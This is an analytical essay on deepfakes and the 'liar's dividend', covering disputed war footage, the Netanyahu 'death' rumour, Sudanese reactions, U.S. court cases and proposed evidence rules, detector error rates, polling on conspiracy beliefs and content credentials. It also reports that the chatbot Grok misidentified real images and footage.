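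The American government's response doesn't fit the liar's dividend. Trump had blamed Iran the day before the video appeared. Afterwards he called the Tomahawk "very generic" and said other countries bought it, according to CBS News. He was disputing who fired the missile, and published accounts don't report that he called the video fake. Doubts about the video came from people online and, briefly, from Farid himself.

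Other genuine footage of the attack did attract false denials, which didn't depend on AI. The German broadcaster DW debunked a claim that one video came from an attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War* documents how Grok, the chatbot on X, gave users the same wrong answer and misidentified photographs of the victims' graves as being from Jakarta.

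Trump did blame AI for other pictures from the war, writing that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning. Plenty of war footage was fake, which makes such a blanket claim hard to refute. An official Iranian account illustrated the school strike with a photograph of a bloodied backpack that the news agency AFP judged very likely AI-generated, according to Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* (2026). The deaths were real, but anyone who wanted to dismiss the evidence for them could now point to that image.

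### Proving that Netanyahu was alive

In the second week of the war, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He gave a press conference by video on 12 March, and people circulated a blurred still from it in which he seemed to have six fingers. The apparent sixth finger was the bulge of his palm. Grok nevertheless told users that the footage was AI-generated.

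Three days later Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, joking about the rumours and holding up both hands. Viewers now objected that his coffee did not spill and that his pocket seemed to jump. GetReal, Farid's company, found no sign of generation or manipulation in the sound or picture (Tuquero, 2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*). The café published its own photographs of the visit. Three expert teams recruited by the human rights organisation WITNESS also found the video very likely authentic (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*). A team at Northwestern University got mixed results.

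Viewers of a third video, filmed outdoors, complained about a disappearing ring, which was probably an effect of compression. X users attached a Community Note, a user-written correction, warning that the clip was fake. People compared his ears with old photographs after a fourth video showed him with the American ambassador.

In Farid's account, the person who denies a recording has something to hide. Here the man in the recordings was telling the truth, and strangers, some of whom presumably wished him dead, called the recordings fake. This problem is wider than the liar's dividend, and Schiff and colleagues did not test it.

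It is unclear how many people believed the rumour that Netanyahu was dead. Tuquero cites a count of 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" across six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but such a count can include people mocking or correcting the rumour. Chowdhury writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him, but the article shows only that the doubters were loud and persistent, not that more people came to doubt him.

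Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, told Chowdhury that human rights groups have started getting genuine footage checked before anyone disputes it, because they expect it to be called fake. The checking takes time and money even when no one ends up disputing the footage.

### When a detector gets it wrong

Doubters of the café video had a number to quote. One detection tool had rated it 96.9% AI-generated, while others reached the opposite result.

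After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, official Israeli accounts posted a photograph of a burnt body, which they said was a baby's, and a free online detector labelled it AI-generated. Farid found no sign that it was, according to 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that the same tool classed one copy of the photograph as AI and another as genuine. The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023) recounts that several other specialists agreed AI was probably not involved, but by then the doubts had spread widely.

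Farid's finding applied only to the photograph of a burnt body, which Israel released after claims that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies. No public evidence had appeared for those claims, and the photograph, though authentic, could not confirm them.

Even a much better detector would produce many errors of this kind, because most recordings are real. Suppose that 1,000 clips are circulating and 50 of them are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real clips. On average it flags:

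- 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 fakes
- 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 real clips

Half of the flagged clips are therefore real, even though the detector classifies 95% of all the clips correctly. It is far more reliable when it passes a clip than when it flags one, since only two or three of the 905 clips it passes are fake.

The share of flagged clips that are real depends on how common fakes are. If 500 of the 1,000 clips were fake, only one flagged clip in 20 would be real. Farid's cases are closer to this example, since people send him files they already suspect. He can also combine several kinds of evidence. When a member of the public pastes ordinary news photographs into a free website, a larger share of the flagged images would be real.

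Someone who wants to dismiss a real video can also run it through several detectors and publish only a result that calls it fake. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5% of real clips, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one flags a given real clip is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

### Who accepts a denial? Evidence from Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting a civil war against the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) classified the most-liked replies to two posts on X to study how people in Sudan reacted to real and fabricated recordings.

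In one post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol responded to a genuine leaked recording of himself and two others making damaging remarks about the 2018 revolution. He used both tactics that Schiff and colleagues describe, saying that hostile groups had made the recording and that AI could now imitate anyone, even the dead. Of 105 replies, 96 expressed distrust of his post and two accepted it.

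The other post, from March 2024, contained a fabricated recording in which the army's leader seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 replies, 87 expressed distrust and ten expressed trust. The totals for the two posts can't be used to compare doubt about real and fake footage, because people who distrusted Ardol were mostly rejecting his claim that the real recording was fake.

Only about a tenth of the reasons people gave for distrusting the fabricated recording had to do with AI. The most common was dislike of the person who posted it. Some people accepted the recording and defended the orders. In Ardol's case, about a third of the reasons were that AI could not have made the recording. One commenter pointed to overlapping voices, which seemed beyond the software of 2023. That argument was sensible then, but it gets weaker as generators improve.

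These were small samples of people who chose to comment, and Mohamed had to infer their beliefs from what they wrote. A reply that attacks a politician's character may not show whether its writer thinks a recording is real.

In a third Sudanese case, hatred of the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti made genuine recordings of him easier to reject, whereas Ardol's poor reputation had made people more willing to believe a genuine recording. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti was dead and that videos of him alive were AI-generated. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later questioned 378 people who had heard the rumour and then seen one of these videos. Of these people, 47.4% disbelieved the video or were unsure. Mohamed attributes this partly to hope, since some Sudanese thought Hemedti deserved to die and others thought his death might end the war.

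## Whether trust in recorded evidence is collapsing: the courts and the public

Courts have formal rules for deciding whether a recording is genuine. A party offering evidence must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Under the American federal rules, the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find a video genuine. If it could, the jury sees the video and decides for itself. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that proposes changes to these rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A party can usually meet it by calling a witness who knows the voice on a tape.

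### Genuine recordings challenged in court

In the deepfake defence, a party argues without supporting evidence that an authentic recording may be a deepfake. Tesla's lawyers tried a version of it in 2023. A man had died when his Tesla crashed while using its self-driving feature. His family's lawyers quoted Elon Musk's claim at a 2016 conference that two Tesla models could already drive more safely than a person. Video of the conference had been on YouTube for nearly seven years, but Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk was the subject of many deepfakes and described several, according to WGCU News' *People are trying to claim real videos are deepfakes*.

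Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's argument "deeply troubling", because it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then disown it. She ordered Musk to testify under oath. Farid called the argument "the classic liar's dividend". Tesla settled the case in April 2024, so no jury considered it.

Two men on trial over the January 6 attack on the Capitol also claimed that AI could have created or altered video of them there. One man's lawyers cited a deepfake of Barack Obama, made by researchers in 2017, as a reason to doubt riot footage from YouTube. Both trials ended in guilty verdicts. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who has studied deepfakes in court since 2020, called such arguments "Hail Mary passes", after the desperate last throws in American football.

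More recent attempts have mostly failed too, though some took considerable work to rebut. The papers for the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describe a man suing a Las Vegas casino who said that someone had inserted words he never said into police and casino footage. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The judge rejected the claim only after watching the footage and receiving a sworn statement from the police and a forensic analyst's report from the casino's side.

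Juries may still hear the defence that a recording is fake after a judge has rejected it. In Iowa, a man accused of sexual abuse argued throughout his trial that a video of the act might be a deepfake. The appeal court called this conjecture and upheld the use of the video, but it treated the video's authenticity as a question for the jury. A federal judge in California refused to let a defendant inspect wiretap equipment but left him free to tell jurors that the recordings were fabricated. Judges are rejecting the defence when they decide what evidence to admit, but how jurors respond to it is much less clear.

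### Fabricated recordings offered as evidence

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman spoke in a monotone and that her mouth did not match her words. She looked and sounded different in another video in the case. One file's metadata (the data a device stores about a recording) listed an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account required a feature found only on much newer phones. In 2025 Kolakowski ruled that AI had generated the testimony and dismissed the whole case to punish the plaintiffs.

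This success is only mildly reassuring. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the rules committee, thinks the video was one of the worst-made deepfakes ever. Kolakowski also suspected other items, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

In a Texas case with worse consequences, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the charges without explanation, and the details came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant in January 2026. The committee's papers do not say whether AI produced the material, but the case shows that a fabricated recording can do serious harm before any judge considers its authenticity.

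### Do courts need new rules?

Pfefferkorn thinks the existing rules are enough, for reasons summarised in Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026). Courts questioned double-exposed photographs in the 1860s and later coped with Photoshop. Lawyers can challenge where a file came from and who handled it, and judges can require a witness who vouches for a video to have been present at the events. Pfefferkorn also knows of no lawyer who has knowingly offered a deepfake. A lawyer who did so could be disbarred, a threat that one member of the rules committee called "the greatest safeguard" in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. That threat doesn't deter people who represent themselves, though, and a lawyer may not know that a client's recording is fake.

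Beyond admissibility, Farid worries that once people doubt all recorded evidence, nobody will know how to "reason about the world". In court, he wants experts to explain their findings. He told Scientific American that when he testifies that something is fake, he never gives a computer's output as the reason. He tells the judge and jury which trace he looked for and shows them that he found it.

This is a sensible demand, because the other side can question a visible trace far more easily than a bare score of "86% likely fake". But it doesn't answer Pfefferkorn's main worry about the deepfake defence, which is cost. If jurors come to expect proof that every recording is real, the party with the genuine recording will have to pay for that proof, and may lose if they can't afford an expert.

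Capra identifies a gap in the existing rules. Even when a party has good evidence that a recording is fake, the judge must admit it if a reasonable jury could think it genuine. In a Virginia case, a judge accepted a disputed phone recording because a witness recognised the defendant's voice. Recognising a voice is weak proof now, given how often Barrington and colleagues' listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker, although those listeners were judging strangers' voices.

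The committee's draft Rule 901(c) would deal with baseless denials and plausible fakes in two steps:

1. The party challenging a recording must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it. Saying that it might be a deepfake is not enough.
2. If the challenger does this, the party offering the recording must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

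A New York decision from February 2026 is the best argument for some rule of this kind. The FBI had found three videos on the computer of a man who said he had hacked into a home security camera. The videos appeared to show a woman's live-in boyfriend sexually abusing her 14-year-old daughter, and a family court ruled that the mother had failed to protect the girl. New York's highest court reversed the ruling four to three because the county had not properly authenticated the videos.

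In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, an investigator had testified that the living room in the videos matched the family's. Chief Judge Wilson (2026) responded that deepfakes make this kind of matching "more suspect", because forgers build on real places and people. Judge Troutman objected in dissent that nobody had used the word "deepfake" in the family court.

Wilson relied mainly on a 1999 precedent about a shop's robbery tape, and the hacker never testified, so the county might have lost anyway. The court did not find that the videos were fake. Still, the decision complicates the claim that courts dismiss unsupported doubts about recordings, because the judges raised such a doubt in their own reasoning and counted it against the evidence.

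### What federal judges report

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked judges whether anyone had challenged a recording or photograph in their courts as a deepfake. Of the 931 who replied, 914 (98%) said no and 15 said yes. Those 15 reported roughly 24 to 28 challenges over two years. That may be an overcount, because one of the four cases the researchers could trace was a dispute about a zoomed-in clip.

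Five of the 15 judges who had met a challenge wanted the rules on authenticity changed, as did 55% of those who had never met one. Starling Lab's summary of Pfefferkorn's talk mentions the five but not the second group. A group of 15 is too small to show whether experience makes judges less worried.

The survey asked about challenges, so a fake that nobody noticed would count as "no". More than half the judges did not reply, and the survey left out state courts, which hear most family and criminal cases and produced the Mendones, Iowa and New York rulings. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, take a threatening message to any courthouse and get a restraining order against him. Judges "will sign every single time", he said. Such requests are often urgent, and the accused person may not be there to object.

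In May 2026 the committee decided not to change the authentication rule for now because it had found so few examples, but it is keeping Rule 901(c) ready in case they multiply. It also revised Rule 707, a separate proposal on evidence that everyone agrees AI produced, but did not send it out for more public comment. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

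Waiting is reasonable given the numbers, but it is risky because a new rule takes years to take effect. Capra calculated that even a rule released for comment last spring could not have taken effect before December 2028.

Canada has also relied on existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises guidance that the council issued in October 2026. Under the guidance, judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence. They should not accept the claim just because the technology exists, or dismiss it without considering it.

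### Is shared reality disappearing?

Farid's largest claim is about the public, which lacks the time, sworn witnesses and duty to reach a decision that judges have. He thinks a society that can't agree that "two plus two is four" faces an existential threat. In June 2026 he still said that people disagreeing over what is real scares him most, according to Ground News' *I've Studied Deepfakes for 2 Decades* (2026).

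The three figures he gave in 2024 are roughly in line with published polls, though the wording matters:

- **Bill Gates and COVID (Farid: 20%).** A 2021 YouGov poll did find 20% who thought it definitely or probably true that vaccines contained microchips, but the question blamed the government and did not say that anyone had created the virus.
- **Climate change as a hoax (Farid: about 30%).** Public Policy Polling found 37% in 2013, while YouGov found 17% in 2019 when it asked about man-made warming.
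- **A Trump win in 2020 (Farid: half of Republicans).** In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2021, 53% of Republicans called Trump the "true president". When CNN asked in 2023 whether Joe Biden's win was legitimate, 69% of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters said no.

But his comparison with the past is wrong. He put belief in older conspiracy theories, including those about 9/11 and Obama's birthplace, at 4% to 9%. In a 2006 Scripps Howard poll, 36% thought it likely that federal officials had taken part in the 9/11 attacks or deliberately let them happen. In 2010, 27% told CNN that Obama was probably or definitely born abroad. In 1976, Gallup found that 81% thought there had been a conspiracy to kill President Kennedy.

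Joseph Uscinski and colleagues tracked American belief in 46 conspiracy theories, some across half a century, and found no systematic increase (*Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, 2022). QAnon is one exception. The polling organisation PRRI classed 14% of Americans as believers in 2021 and 23% in 2023. But Farid's claim that conspiracy belief in general recently rose from single figures to between 20% and 50% is not accurate.

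Farid concedes that deepfakes are not the main cause of such beliefs either. In California magazine's recorded talk, he said that January 6 was "not a deepfake powered lie". He adds that people who accept these theories must also believe that governments, journalists and scientists are hiding the truth. That distrust may well come first. Gallup found that 32% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 2016, before the word "deepfake" existed, and 31% in 2024.

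Farid predicted that if Trump lost in 2024, fake recordings of election-rigging would lead to something far worse than January 6. Trump won, so the prediction was never tested. The evidence shows that false beliefs can cause serious harm, such as vaccine refusal and political violence, but it falls well short of showing an "existential" threat.

### Do deepfakes make people trust less?

Deepfakes could still be making an old problem worse. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, reports an early test with 2,005 people in Britain. Some watched a short clip of a fake Obama insulting Trump, while others saw the full video, which reveals the deception. About one person in six believed Obama had said it, and about a third were unsure. The short clips left more people unsure than the full video did, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media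 less.

This study does not prove that deepfakes erode trust, although it is often cited as proof. Every participant saw a version of the deepfake, so there was no comparison with people who had seen none. The link between uncertainty and trust was also only a correlation.

Warnings about deepfakes may do more damage than the deepfakes themselves. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not help people recognise manipulated videos and made them more likely to think real ones were fake. This fits Chesney and Citron's forecast that public warnings would help liars. Schiff and colleagues, by contrast, found that trust in the media was no lower when politicians falsely claimed fakery than when they stayed silent.

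*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), by Filipe Campante and colleagues, describes a larger test at a German newspaper, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The newspaper showed a random group of readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news fell slightly, by 0.1 standard deviations, and they trusted the newspaper itself less too. Yet they visited its site 2.5% more often afterwards, and fewer of them cancelled their subscriptions. They seem to have become warier of news in general and to have valued a reputable source more. These people already read a serious newspaper, so people who distrust all journalists might react differently.

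Philosophers disagree about what is at stake. Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings not only inform us but also keep witnesses honest, because anyone who lies about an event knows that a recording might expose the lie. If recordings lose their authority, ordinary testimony becomes less reliable too. Her argument makes Farid's worry stronger than he does, since it explains how doubt about video could spread to events that nobody filmed.

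Joshua Habgood-Coote replies in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that we could rely on photographs and films because photographers, editors and archivists followed certain norms and punished those who broke them, not simply because the recordings were mechanical. People have faked both since they were invented. On this view, deepfakes are mainly a social problem, and societies can adapt their practices again. Techdirt's *Deception & Trust* (2019) makes the related argument that viewers judge a clip less by how realistic it looks than by whether they trust the person who shared it.

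The courts fit Habgood-Coote's account quite well, because they have always asked where a recording came from and who will vouch for it. His reply is less reassuring about social media, where clips often arrive with no known source and few people lose anything by sharing a fake. Practices can adapt, but they may not adapt quickly.

### What Farid thinks would help

Content credentials are signed data attached to a media file that record its origin and edits. A camera or an AI generator adds a digital signature when it creates the file, and software can later check whether the file has been changed. Farid wants this to work from "glass to glass", meaning from the device that makes an image to the screen that displays it. In 2024 OpenAI was already attaching credentials to the images its models generated, and LinkedIn was using the credentials to label those images as AI-generated.

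Farid calls credentials "necessary but not sufficient" and compares them to health warnings on tobacco. Credentials depend on companies cooperating, and he doubts that all of them will. A forger can also use a generator that adds no credentials, or strip them out. Most genuine recordings don't have credentials either, so a missing credential proves nothing.

Pfefferkorn objects that people may treat a missing credential as suspicious anyway. She points to $9,000 cameras that have the technology, and fears that lawyers will encourage jurors to doubt pictures from ordinary phones. People who are already less likely to be believed would suffer most. The price gap is narrowing, since Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs every photograph taken with its camera app. But older phones and most security cameras will remain in use for years. Until credentials are common, liars could use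 a missing signature as a new excuse to dismiss a genuine recording.

Farid also wants victims to be able to sue companies that knew, or should have known, that their products would cause harm. He argues that Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, probably doesn't protect AI companies, because a generated image is the company's own content. He wants to change Section 230 so that it no longer protects social media companies either. He now calls the TAKE IT DOWN Act "a terrible law", because it doesn't hold the makers of "nudify" apps accountable and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image. He would rather pursue the hosting companies, app stores and payment services that these apps depend on.

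That could reduce sexual abuse and fraud, where there is a product and an identifiable victim. It would do little about false denials, because a politician who calls a genuine video fake doesn't need to use an AI product, so there may be no company to sue.

Farid's simplest advice is to stop getting news from social media, which he says "was not designed to get reliable information". This advice also best fits his view that social media is more to blame than AI. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers moved slightly in this direction when they learned how good the fakes were. But Farid doubts that many people will follow his advice, because they like news that agrees with them.
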